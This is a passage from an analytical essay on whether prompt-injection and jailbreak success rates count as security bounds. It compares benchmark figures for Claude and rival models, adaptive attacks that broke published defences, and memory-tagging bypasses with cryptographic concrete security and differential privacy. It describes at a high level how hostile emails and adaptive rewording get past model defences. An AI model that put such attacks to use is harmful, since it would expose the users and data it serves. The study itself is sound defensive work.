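Counting tries also leaves out part of what Littlewood and colleagues meant by effort. A hostile email written in seconds counts as one try, and so does one written after weeks of practice on the attacker's own copy of the assistant.

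### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks broke through its defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the attacks came from a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which thousands of experts attacked leading models. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several of those models and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. One set of results covered only indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content such as an email or a web page. A second set also included direct attacks and "jailbreaks", which try to get a model past its safety rules.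 It is unclear which set The Decoder's figures belong to.

Anthropic also does not define the target of an attacker's 100 attempts. The following calculation assumes that all 100 are made against one fixed target, such as one task with one harmful goal, and that each percentage is a share of targets. It illustrates what could produce such figures and does not establish how this model behaves.

If every target had the same 4.7% chance of falling on every try, the formula for repeated tries would give

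1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%.

The first prediction is a little high. The second is far too high, since more than a third of the targets had held out.

Now suppose that 63% of the targets can fall and the others never do. For the average over all targets to be 4.7% on the first try, those that can fall must do so with probability 4.7/63, or about 7.5%. After *k* tries, the share that has fallen is

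0.63 × (1 − 0.925^*k*),

which gives about 34% at 10 tries and 63% at 100. Two of the three reported figures went into choosing the numbers for this mixture, so only the agreement at 10 tries is any sort of test.

Other mixtures pass the same test. In the last row of this table, no target is immune, but 41% of them fall only once in 1,000 tries on average:

| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
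|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | no figure |
| All targets at 4.7% per try | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 63% at 7.5% per try, the rest never | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 59% at 7.9% per try, the rest at 0.1% | 4.7% | 33.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |

The two mixtures are almost indistinguishable up to 100 tries. By 1,000 they differ by 22 percentage points, and by 10,000 attacks have succeeded against practically every target in the last row. A curve that ends at 100 tries cannot show whether R(*e*) levels off above zero, the question Littlewood and colleagues raised about unlimited effort.

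In both mixtures the overall hazard rate falls because attacks break the weak targets early and leave the strong ones, not because attackers run out of good ideas or targets get tougher. In the mixture with immune targets, the chance that the next try succeeds is 4.7% at the start, 3.3% for targets that have survived 10 tries, and about 0.005% for those that have survived 100.

The algebra is the same as for the attacker who gave even odds that the assistant was immune. But that attacker was unsure about one assistant, whereas here 37% of the targets are immune, and more testing would not remove the differences between them.

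### Why the average is not enough

The mixture also helps to show how an owner would least like attackers to divide their effort. An attacker who makes 100 tries at one randomly chosen target has a 63% chance of breaching it, while one who makes a single try at each of 100 randomly chosen targets has a 99% chance of at least one breach. So the simple formula with the average rate is right for a thief who will take any company's invoices, but badly wrong for one who wants a particular company's.

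Either attacker succeeds 4.7 times on average. If every success does the same harm, the average rate is all we need to estimate the total harm. But if the first success does nearly all the harm, for instance because the attacker then has the invoices, we also need to know how the successes are spread.

The spread can even reverse a comparison. The invented assistant obeys 1 in 1,000 hostile emails, whichever user's mailbox they arrive in. A second assistant might obey 1 in 5 hostile emails in 1% of mailboxes, perhaps because of an unusual setting, and none in the others. Its average rate is 1 in 500, twice the first assistant's. But after 1,000 hostile emails to one mailbox, the probability of a leak is 63% with the first assistant and 1% with the second. A buyer who saw only the averages would pick the wrong one for protection against a persistent attacker. The company could also look for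 the second assistant's weak mailboxes and fix them.

Anthropic's more recent tests show that real results can be just as uneven. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each scenario. The last column below shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success, on average, if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed. All rows are for models that reason at length before acting, without additional safeguards.

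| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that fell | Expected at one constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |

In the computer-use test, where the model operates a screen much as a person would, 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, a rate of 0.54%. All 15 successes were in one scenario, which had a success rate of 7.5%. The other 13 had a rate of zero, so the average does not describe any of the 14 scenarios.

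The scenarios may not be the only reason the successes are concentrated. If an automated attacker sends 200 variations on one idea, the variations will tend to fail together, which would also concentrate the successes. Either way, a model that assumes a constant rate and independent tries does not fit the results.

The two ways of counting can also move in opposite directions. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, was run on the coding test with and without probes, a safeguard that checks incoming content for hidden instructions. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 8 to 11. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Still, if a company published only one of these measures, its choice would determine whether the probes appeared to help or hurt.

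### The figures in July 2026

The benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 figures is no longer in use at Anthropic, because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Its replacement draws on a newer contest and concentrates on indirect prompt injection. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, and the harm they aim for includes leaking private data and making unintended payments. Anthropic gives these probabilities that an attacker succeeds within the stated number of attempts:

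| Model (developer) | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | – | 43.9% |

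One attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen on Opus 5. Anthropic produced these figures for its own and its competitors' models, although Gray Swan, the British and American government AI testing institutes and other developers helped to build the benchmark. The conditions did not obviously favour Anthropic, because it tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

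The constant-rate formula again gives rates that are too high. From the single-attempt figures, it predicts about 3% for Opus 5 and 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol at 15 attempts, while the reported rates are 2.0% and 20.0%. The gap is smaller than in the tests with 200 attempts, partly because fewer weak targets drop out in 15 attempts.

The difference between the 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't measure progress, because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts all changed. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 took the same test, and the rate at 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

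The attacks in this benchmark are also a fixed collection, which people found by working against earlier models. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on such a collection and still be open to new attacks, so it also tests with adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the defence. Its results for Opus 5 vary with the test. The attack success rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts on the fixed collection, while Shade succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with 10 attempts at each.

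## Probabilities that security engineering already accepts

All the figures for Claude and competing models come from attacks that people have tried. Cryptographers also attach probabilities to security, but theirs are meant to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers rely on these probabilities every day, including engineers who would reject a lock that opens for 1 visitor in 100.

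### Why encryption has to allow some failure

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key so that only people with the key can read it. Under the strictest definition, perfect secrecy, an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the message from its scrambled form. Claude Shannon proved that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. In practice, the key must be as long as everything it protects, which is impractical for someone with gigabytes to encrypt.

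The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* explains that a shorter key always allows two attacks, however well the cipher is designed. An attacker who has a few messages and their encrypted versions can try every key until one fits, which almost always works given enough time. The attacker can also guess a single key, which takes hardly any time and works with probability 1/|*K*|, where |*K*| is the number of possible keys. A usable definition of security therefore has to limit the attacker's resources and tolerate a small chance of success.

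Cryptographers call the resulting approach concrete security. A scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if every attacker with resources up to *t* breaks it with probability at most ε. The security function R(*t*) is then at least 1 − ε for every attacker. In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) called security "inherently quantitative" and wanted designers to be able to compare schemes by how secure they are, instead of sorting them into secure and insecure.

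The students' attacks at Chalmers were hard to measure because nobody could add a day of machine time to an hour of a person's time. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, avoid that problem by setting separate limits on the attacker's computing time, the number of messages the attacker can get the system to encrypt, and the total length of the results. They separate these limits because getting material from the system is usually harder for attackers than computing on their own machines.

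A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If the defender picks one at random and the attacker can do no better than try keys one by one, *t* tries succeed with probability *t*/2^128. *Computational Security* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives approximate prices for computing. The table below combines them with this formula and assumes, in the attacker's favor, that a processor can test one key per cycle, its smallest step. The 56-bit column applies to DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s.

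| Attacker spends | Cycles | Chance of finding a 56-bit key | Chance of finding a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2^55 | 50% | 1 in 9 × 10^21 |
| $130,000 | 2^65 | 100% | 1 in 9 × 10^18 |
| $130 million | 2^75 | 100% | 1 in 9 × 10^15 |
| $20 trillion | 2^92 | 100% | 1 in 7 × 10^10 |

Neither key is unbreakable. Engineers accept the longer one and reject the shorter one because of the size of the numbers.

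The table also shows why this kind of claim has to include *t*. As the textbook points out, a bound for attackers who compute for five years implies nothing about attackers who compute for ten, and "five years" means little unless we know which computers they have.

### A PIN with three tries

The bank card is a more familiar example, with a much larger ε. Suppose a bank gives each card a random four-digit PIN, and the card stops working after three wrong guesses. A thief's first guess is right with probability 1/10,000. The second guess matters only if the first was wrong, and then 9,999 PINs remain, so the probability that the thief gets in on the second guess is

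(9,999/10,000) × (1/9,999) = 1/10,000.

The third guess works out the same way, for a total of 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. The thief has the same chance with any three different PINs, in any order, so skill and computing power don't help.

Encryption has a small ε because trying so many keys would take too much computation. The PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so its ε depends on the rule that blocks the card after a few wrong guesses. If the same four digits protected an encrypted file that the thief had copied, nothing would limit the guesses, and the thief could open the file within a second.

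The 0.03% also depends on how the PIN was chosen. Suppose customers choose their own, and 10% choose 1234, 5% choose 1111 and 2% choose 0000. A thief who tries those three succeeds with 17% of cards. The card and its blocking rule are the same, but the thief can now benefit from knowing which PINs people tend to choose.

Finally, the figure applies to one card. A thief who steals 1,000 cards with random PINs has about a 26% chance of getting into at least one, so a bank that cares about its total losses has to account for the number of thefts.

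### Random secrets and samples of attacks

The thief's 0.03% is a probability over the defender's random choice of secret, unlike a benchmark's figure, which is taken over a collection of attacks. Let *A* be an attacker, *K* the secret that the defender picks at random, and *a* a single attack from the benchmark's collection.

| | Concrete security | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | max over *A* of P_*K*(*A* succeeds) ≤ ε | P_*a*(*a* succeeds) = *p* |
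| What varies at random | The defender's secret, *K* | The attack, *a* |
| Whom the figure covers | Every attacker with resources up to *t* | Attackers whose attacks resemble the collection |

To check the concrete security formula, we take the best attacker that the budget allows and work out how often the defender's random choice would let that attacker in. To get the benchmark figure, we keep the system fixed and count how many of the collected attacks work. (A tester who runs each attack several times also averages over the system's own randomness.)

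Two manufacturers sell door locks that take a four-digit code. One sets a random code on each lock, and the other sets 7391 on every lock. A tester buys one of each and tries all 10,000 codes. Exactly one code opens each lock, so both have a benchmark attack success rate of 1 in 10,000. No attacker with a single try can do better than that against the first lock, but anyone who has seen the second lock's code on the internet can open it. The maximum success rate over attackers is therefore 1 in 10,000 for the first lock and 100% for the second.

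If an attack in a benchmark works 5% of the time, the best attack works at least that often, so a benchmark can refute a claim of (*t*, ε)-security but can't establish one. Bellare calls attacks and proofs complementary because attacks measure how insecure a scheme is and proofs limit how insecure it could be. For one widely used scheme, a known attack works after about as many messages as the proof allows, so the proof's limit is close to the best possible. Tests of language models provide only attacks, so they don't limit how insecure a model could be.

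A claim of (*t*, ε)-security resembles a binary claim because it must hold for every attacker within the budget, and one such attacker who does better than ε refutes it. Noninterference has the same form, with ε equal to zero and no limit on the number of commands an attacker may try. Cryptographers brought probability into security while still making claims about every attacker within a budget, which is probably the main reason that engineers trained to think in absolutes are comfortable with it.

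Engineers are not always so strict, since they also accept error rates for fingerprint readers. These rates come from tests on samples of people, so they are more like benchmark figures than like the odds of guessing a PIN.

### What the proofs assume

Calculating the chance of guessing a PIN in three tries takes only arithmetic. The bound for a 128-bit key also assumes that attackers have no method much faster than trying keys, and nobody knows how to prove this for any cipher in everyday use.

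Cryptographers deal with this by proving conditional results. Bellare explains the method, called a reduction. Suppose someone had a program that could break a messaging system built on a certain cipher. The proof shows how to turn that program into one that breaks the cipher. So if nobody can break the cipher, nobody can break the system. Bellare finds the usual name, "provable security", somewhat misleading, since the proof only connects the security of one thing to that of another.

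His example is the CBC MAC, which uses a cipher to compute a short code from a message and a secret key. A recipient who has the key can check the code to detect forged or altered messages. If an attacker has seen *q* messages with correct codes, each at most *n* blocks long, the chance of forging a code for a new message is at most

ε + (3*q*²*n*² + 1)/2^*l*,

where *l* is the length of a block in bits and ε is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a truly random function with comparable effort. DES has 64-bit blocks. After about a million messages (2^20) of 16 blocks each, the second term is about 1 in 22,000. After 16 times as many messages it is 1.2%, because the term grows with the square of *q*. With 128-bit blocks it would still be below 1 in 10^21.

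The second term is proved as a theorem, but the first, ε, is a judgment about the cipher, based largely on the fact that capable people have tried to break it and failed. Anderson distrusted this kind of evidence when it came from tiger teams, and Bellare concedes that designing good ciphers is more an art than a science.

Cryptographers' ε also depends to some extent on a benchmark, but the evidence for a cipher is better than the evidence for an email assistant for two reasons. First, a cipher is small, public and shared by many products, so researchers everywhere can attack the same one for decades, whereas a company may replace the model in its assistant every few months. Second, researchers have already broken language models of this kind, which is evidence against the corresponding assumption for the assistant, that no email works much more often than the average one.

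We can now state what a rate must satisfy to count as a security bound in the stronger sense:

1. The claim defines a breach and a budget for the attacker, and something real keeps attackers within the budget, such as the price of computing or a rule that blocks the card.
2. The rate is an upper limit for every attacker within that budget, including adaptive attackers and attackers with methods that nobody has seen.
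3. The chance comes from a random choice on the defender's side. Attackers can't change its odds, and they learn nothing about it beyond what the calculation already allows for (as it does for a thief who learns that a guess was wrong).
4. The claim lists any unproved assumptions, so that other people can attack them.

A rate can meet all four conditions and still be too high to accept. Meeting them only settles what the number means.

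### Memory tags that an attacker has to guess

Many serious attacks on phones and computers exploit mistakes in how a program uses memory, such as writing past the end of the space it reserved or using space it has already given up. Arm, whose processor designs run most phones, created the Memory Tagging Extension to catch such mistakes. According to *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the processor attaches a 4-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory and keeps a matching tag in each pointer, the value a program uses to find memory. When the two tags differ, the processor stops the access.

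Four bits allow 16 tags. If the system assigns them at random, a stray pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of carrying the right tag by luck, so the check catches at most 15 out of 16 such errors. That would be a terrible rate for a key. But a wrong guess usually crashes the program and may alert an administrator, so an attacker can't count on many tries. (If the program restarts with fresh tags each time and nobody reacts, the attacker's chance passes 50% at the eleventh try.)

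Designers can also make memory tagging catch some errors with certainty. If neighbouring pieces of memory always have different tags, the check catches every write that spills over into the next piece. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes this rule in the iPhone 17's version of memory tagging. The 1 in 16 chance then applies only to errors that land further away or happen later, so a single product combines a yes-or-no claim about one kind of error with a rate for others.

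The rate meets the third condition only while the tags stay secret, and Kim and colleagues found a way to learn them on Google's Pixel 8 phones. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting that work early, then discarding it if the prediction was wrong. A mismatched tag in discarded work doesn't cause a crash, but on these phones it caused a measurable timing difference, which let the researchers test tags without being caught. They recovered a tag in under four seconds more than 95% of the time, and showed that attackers could use the method against the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel.

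Once attackers know the tag, their chance of passing the check rises from 1 in 16 to nearly 1. A test of the random number generator wouldn't reveal the problem, because the system still picks tags as randomly as before. Apple designed its chips so that tags can't affect the work done ahead of time, and its system frequently restarts the generator from a new random value to make tags harder to predict.

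Even perfect secrecy of the tags limits only attacks that have to guess one. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) reported the first public bypass of Apple's protection on a Mac. According to an ironPeak analysis quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), the flaw was in trusted code with permission to write to the protected memory, and "the tag was always correct". If that is right, the attackers didn't have to guess a tag, so the 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly didn't apply.

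Apple had also tested its design against a sample of attacks. Its researchers tried and failed to rebuild real attacks from earlier years for the new system. The researchers didn't consider this enough, because attackers would adapt, so they also looked for recent flaws that seemed most likely to remain exploitable. This was sensible, but the later bypass shows why such a test can't establish a maximum that holds for all attackers.

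### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a definition of privacy for organisations that want to publish statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. An old survey technique shows how it works. A researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

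A cheat says "yes" with probability 75% and an honest taxpayer with probability 25%. The researcher can still estimate how many people cheat, because the coins have known odds. But a "yes" from one person is weak evidence, because a cheat is only three times as likely to say it as an honest taxpayer. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour had cheated should raise that to 25% after the neighbour says "yes".

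In general, let *M* be the randomised method that produces the published result. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ.

Unlike the ε of cryptography, this ε limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any result, and δ is an allowance for results that break that limit. In the survey, *e*^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1, and δ is zero.

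The guarantee meets the second condition more fully than encryption does. It holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who already knows everything about everyone else in the database, and in the survey it doesn't rely on an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to compute. It does need fair coin flips that nobody else can see, and a privacy budget to limit what repeated answers reveal. A person who answers the same question ten times with fresh flips could shift a listener's odds by a factor of up to 3^10, or 59,049, while repeating the first answer would reveal nothing more.

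A valid bound can still be far too weak if the allowance δ is too large. Suppose a company with a million customers publishes each customer's full record with probability 1 in 1,000, and otherwise publishes nothing about that customer. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but exposes about 1,000 people completely. People who use the definition therefore try to keep δ far below one divided by the number of people in the database.

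### The randomness of a language model

A language model's output also depends on random draws made by the defender's program. These draws may not be comparable to a secret key, however, and the email assistant's 1 in 1,000 may not be the odds of a lucky guess.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the assistant obeys a hostile email *x*. The attacker can change *p*(*x*) by rewording the email, because the model computes the probability of each next token from the text it has read, whereas a thief can't make a PIN easier to guess. If some wording raises *p*(*x*) to 99%, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the random draws, and keeping them secret doesn't help.

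The 1 in 1,000 is an average of *p*(*x*) over some collection of emails. If *p*(*x*) were 1 in 1,000 for every possible email, the figure would be a bound in the stronger sense. If instead 1 email in 1,000 works every time, the assistant is like the lock with the factory code. The result of Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 was between these two cases, because an attacker who could pick the one weak scenario would have done far better than the average.

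The company could switch off sampling so that the program always picks the most probable token. Each email would then work every time or never, apart from the effect of small numerical differences between runs. The assistant might still obey 1 in 1,000 of the emails in a test, but hardly any of that rate would come from chance on the defender's side.

Developers can also add randomness that really is secret. Suppose the company's program puts a fresh random 128-bit string before and after each incoming email, and tells the model to treat everything between the two strings as data. A sender would have to guess the string to fake the end of the email, with a chance of about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. This is a sound bound on forging the marker but not on breaches, because, as David C pointed out, the markers are only more tokens for the model to read, and the model may still obey an instruction placed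 between them. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the marker, just as the people who broke Apple's protection didn't need to guess a tag.

To turn the assistant's rate into a bound on breaches, someone would have to show that *p*(*x*) stays below a stated limit for every email an attacker could write. No known method gives a useful limit of that kind for a large language model that reads arbitrary text.

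## The objection that an attacker will find the failures

Without such a limit, the company knows only how often the assistant has obeyed the hostile emails sent to it so far. The software developer Simon Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, thinks that even a low rate is no protection. He writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the attack that gets through. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he also gives a failing grade to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

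### Bridges and tolerances

Willison was answering *The "lethal trifecta"*, a leading article in The Economist from September 2025. The title refers to an AI system that can read secrets, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The article compares AI engineers with the builders of Victorian England, who built everything stronger than it needed to be because they could not be sure of their iron, some of which was poor through incompetence or dishonesty. Bridges still have weight limits well below the load that calculations suggest they could bear.

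Programmers learn to think of a vulnerability as an error that goes away once fixed. According to The Economist, they therefore hope to cure prompt injection with more training data and better instructions, which reduce the risk but can't remove it. The article recommends accepting that a language model will sometimes fail, and planning for this with safety margins and error rates. They could use a more powerful model than the task requires, limit how many outside queries it handles, and avoid giving it access to everything at once.

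Willison mostly agrees with this as a way to build software on language models, but not as a way to make it secure. His standard of comparison is the parameterised query, which he argues protects his systems completely against SQL injection (Willison, 2025). If someone reports a mistake in how he applied these queries, he fixes it and the protection is complete again. He thinks that if the protection worked only 99% of the time, nothing that relies on a relational database would be safe.

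Willison's objection targets the weakest point of the bridge analogy. A Victorian engineer could choose a safety margin because the traffic did not depend on where the bad iron was. If 1 girder in 1,000 was weak, no train driver was looking for it. Even an ironmaster who sold bad iron on purpose could not then choose where the heaviest load would fall.

### What the argument needs

Willison doesn't list his premises, but his conclusion seems to need these four:

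1. An attacker who fails can try again.
2. Trying again is cheap, and nobody punishes a failed attempt.
3. An attacker can steer towards the inputs on which the system fails.
4. One success is enough.

What an attacker needs depends on what the 1% failure rate means. If every attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, he needs to be able to retry. If 1% of possible attacks always work, he needs to find one of them, and a skilled attacker may do that after few failures. Willison's phrase about finding "that attack" fits the second case better.

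### When attackers can try again

If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker succeeds at least once with probability 3% in 3 tries, 63% in 100 and 99% in 459. A defence that works 99% of the time is therefore very poor against someone who can try hundreds of times without penalty. But the ability to retry isn't enough to make a defence poor. An attacker can also retry the PIN on a bank card, and the PIN works only because the card blocks after a few wrong guesses.

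A defender who notices failed attempts can limit an attacker even without a fixed number of tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the defender notices each failed try with probability *d* and shuts the attacker out for good. Let *V* be the chance that the attacker ever succeeds. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails without being noticed and is back at the start, so

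*V* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*V*, which gives *V* = *p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 1% and *d* = 10%, *V* is about 9%, however patient the attacker is. If the defender notices half of the failed tries, *V* falls to 2%.

This works only if the attacker can't come back under another name. A bank can block a card, but someone who writes hostile emails can open a new account in minutes. An attacker may also be able to practise on their own copy of the assistant, where the company would see none of the failures. Lockouts and detection are therefore effective mainly against attackers who have to practise on the real system.

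Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a public challenge that gives some evidence about retries. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, which surprised Willison. The invented assistant, which obeys 1 hostile email in 1,000, would have failed about six times. But the 2,000 participants made only three attempts each on average, so the challenge was a poor test of persistent attackers.

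Irarrázaval, rather than the attackers, paid the $500 it cost to process the attempts. Google also suspended the assistant's account because so many emails were arriving. Suspending a company's account would also block its customers' emails, so an attacker could use a limit on retries to cause harm.

### When one success is enough

Some security practitioners reject the saying that an attacker has to succeed only once. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, complains that it makes anything short of perfection sound worthless and ignores everything a security team does besides finding and fixing bugs. Magonia's *The defenders dilemma is a myth* points out that an intruder who gets into a company's network usually has several steps left and has to get all of them right, because the defenders can catch the intruder at any step.

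That describes many intrusions well, but Magonia allows for exceptions in which the attacker steals data immediately. The email assistant is one of these exceptions, because the attacker has the invoices as soon as the assistant forwards them.

The company can still limit the damage from a successful attack. Suppose each leaked invoice costs it $200, and its mail server refuses to let the assistant forward more than ten messages a day. Then the company can lose at most $2,000 a day through forwarded invoices until somebody notices, even if the attacker has found an email that works every time. If one of those messages could contain the password to the company's bank account, the cap would be almost useless. So whether one success is enough depends on what the assistant can reach, not on its failure rate. For this reason, The Economist's advice to restrict a model's access still holds despite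 Willison's criticism.

### Steering towards the failures

Steering is much harder to limit. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Some of these defences add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate program to detect attacks, and some rely on a secret that the attacker is not supposed to know. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, with these results:

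| Defence | Original or fixed test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | near zero | every case |
| Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| StruQ | – | every case |
| RPO | – | 98% |
| MELON | – | 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | – | above 90% |
| PIGuard | – | 71% |

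More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest, and together they succeeded in every scenario. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selection of the scenarios. The contestants' 100% success rate combines everyone's attempts, so it describes the risk to an owner who faces many attackers, not any one attacker's chance of success.

MetaSecAlign stopped 98% of the attacks in its original test but only 4% of the adaptive ones. The 98% figure was correct for the original attacks, but a serious attacker had no reason to use them.

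Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so readers can't use their figures to rank the defences. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They therefore measured the security function R(*e*) at a large *e*, and their results don't show its value at a small one. A defence that a team of experts can break may still stop someone who sends the same crude email to a million addresses, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

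Newer models fail less often, but adaptive attacks still work against them much more often than fixed ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried to get three Anthropic models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed ways of disguising each request worked in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Because each request was tried six ways, those successes covered at most 1.0% and 0.2% of the requests. The most successful adaptive attack got harmful answers to 8.5% and 5.0% of them.

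That attack succeeded on 8.8% of requests against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, so a newer version isn't necessarily more robust. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. The adaptive attacks mostly succeeded within one or two rounds of rewriting, and further rounds added little. Reacting to the model's answers seems to have helped much more than continuing for more rounds.

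These were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and no human expert took part. We therefore can't infer from the rates how often a skilled person could get an email assistant running on one of these models to follow a hidden instruction.

### A million bugs

Even an attacker who can't steer has an advantage over a defender who is looking for the same flaws. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, showed this with a calculation. (He is not the Anderson who described the reference monitor in 1972.) He supposed that a large product such as Windows 2000 had a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to come across any particular one. Someone who tests the product at random then finds some bug or other about once every

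1,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 1,000 hours.

In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian's job is to find Paddy's way in before Paddy does. Paddy can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, while Brian has the source code, a large staff and 10 million hours of testing a year.

| | Paddy | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing in a year | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
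| Bugs found, on average | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Chance of finding any particular bug | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% |

Brian, the defender, works 10,000 times as hard as Paddy, the attacker, and finds 10,000 times as many bugs, yet there is a 99% chance that he has missed the one Paddy found. Paddy can use any bug, so Brian has to find that particular one. He would need to work 693 million hours to have an even chance of finding it.

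Anderson's printed figures for Brian are 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, which would take 100 million hours a year, not 10 million. Even with 100 million hours a year for ten years, Brian would have only a 63% chance of knowing any particular bug. Paddy would have found about ten bugs by then, and the chance that Brian knew all ten would be about 1%.

The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. If some are much easier, both men will tend to find those first, and Brian's chances improve. The calculation also assumes that every bug gives an attacker a way in. Anderson noted that if only 1% of bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian makes.

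Anderson saw two better solutions. A single change might remove a whole type of bug, as a new compiler might remove bugs that overflow a certain region of memory. Or designers could make the trusted computing base, the part of the system that has to work correctly for the security policy to hold, small enough for testers to find all its bugs. He didn't expect software companies to do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers they wanted to attract.

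Parameterised queries are an example of the first way out, which is why Willison values them so highly. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. A company can collect hostile emails that worked and train its assistant to ignore them, but if a great many other wordings would also work, the company is in a position like Brian's. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that they would, since training on known attacks did little to stop new ones.

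### Improbable events and easy ones

Alex Honnold, who climbs without a rope, is so skilled that he is unlikely to fall on any given climb. The Philosophers' Magazine uses him to show that something unlikely can still happen easily, because one badly placed foot would make him fall.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard proposed a theory of risk based on this distinction in *Risk* (2015). On his "modal" account, the risk of an event depends on how different the world would have to be for it to happen, not on how probable it is. *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard 2022) gives the example of a compulsory lottery in which the winner dies horribly. Each person's chance of winning is tiny, but any of them would win if a few balls fell differently, so he considers everyone in the lottery to be at high risk.

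Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, discuss another of Pritchard's examples. One bomb will go off if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. A second will go off only if three absurd things happen, including the Queen saying a sentence in Polish during her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a 1 in 14 million chance of going off, but thinks the first is much riskier. The 105 people Ebert and colleagues surveyed tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the risks equal.

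Pritchard's distinction captures part of Willison's complaint. A hostile email that the assistant ignores may differ by only a few words from one that it would obey. A breach could easily happen despite the high success rate, because a small change to the email could cause it and an attacker is trying to make that change.

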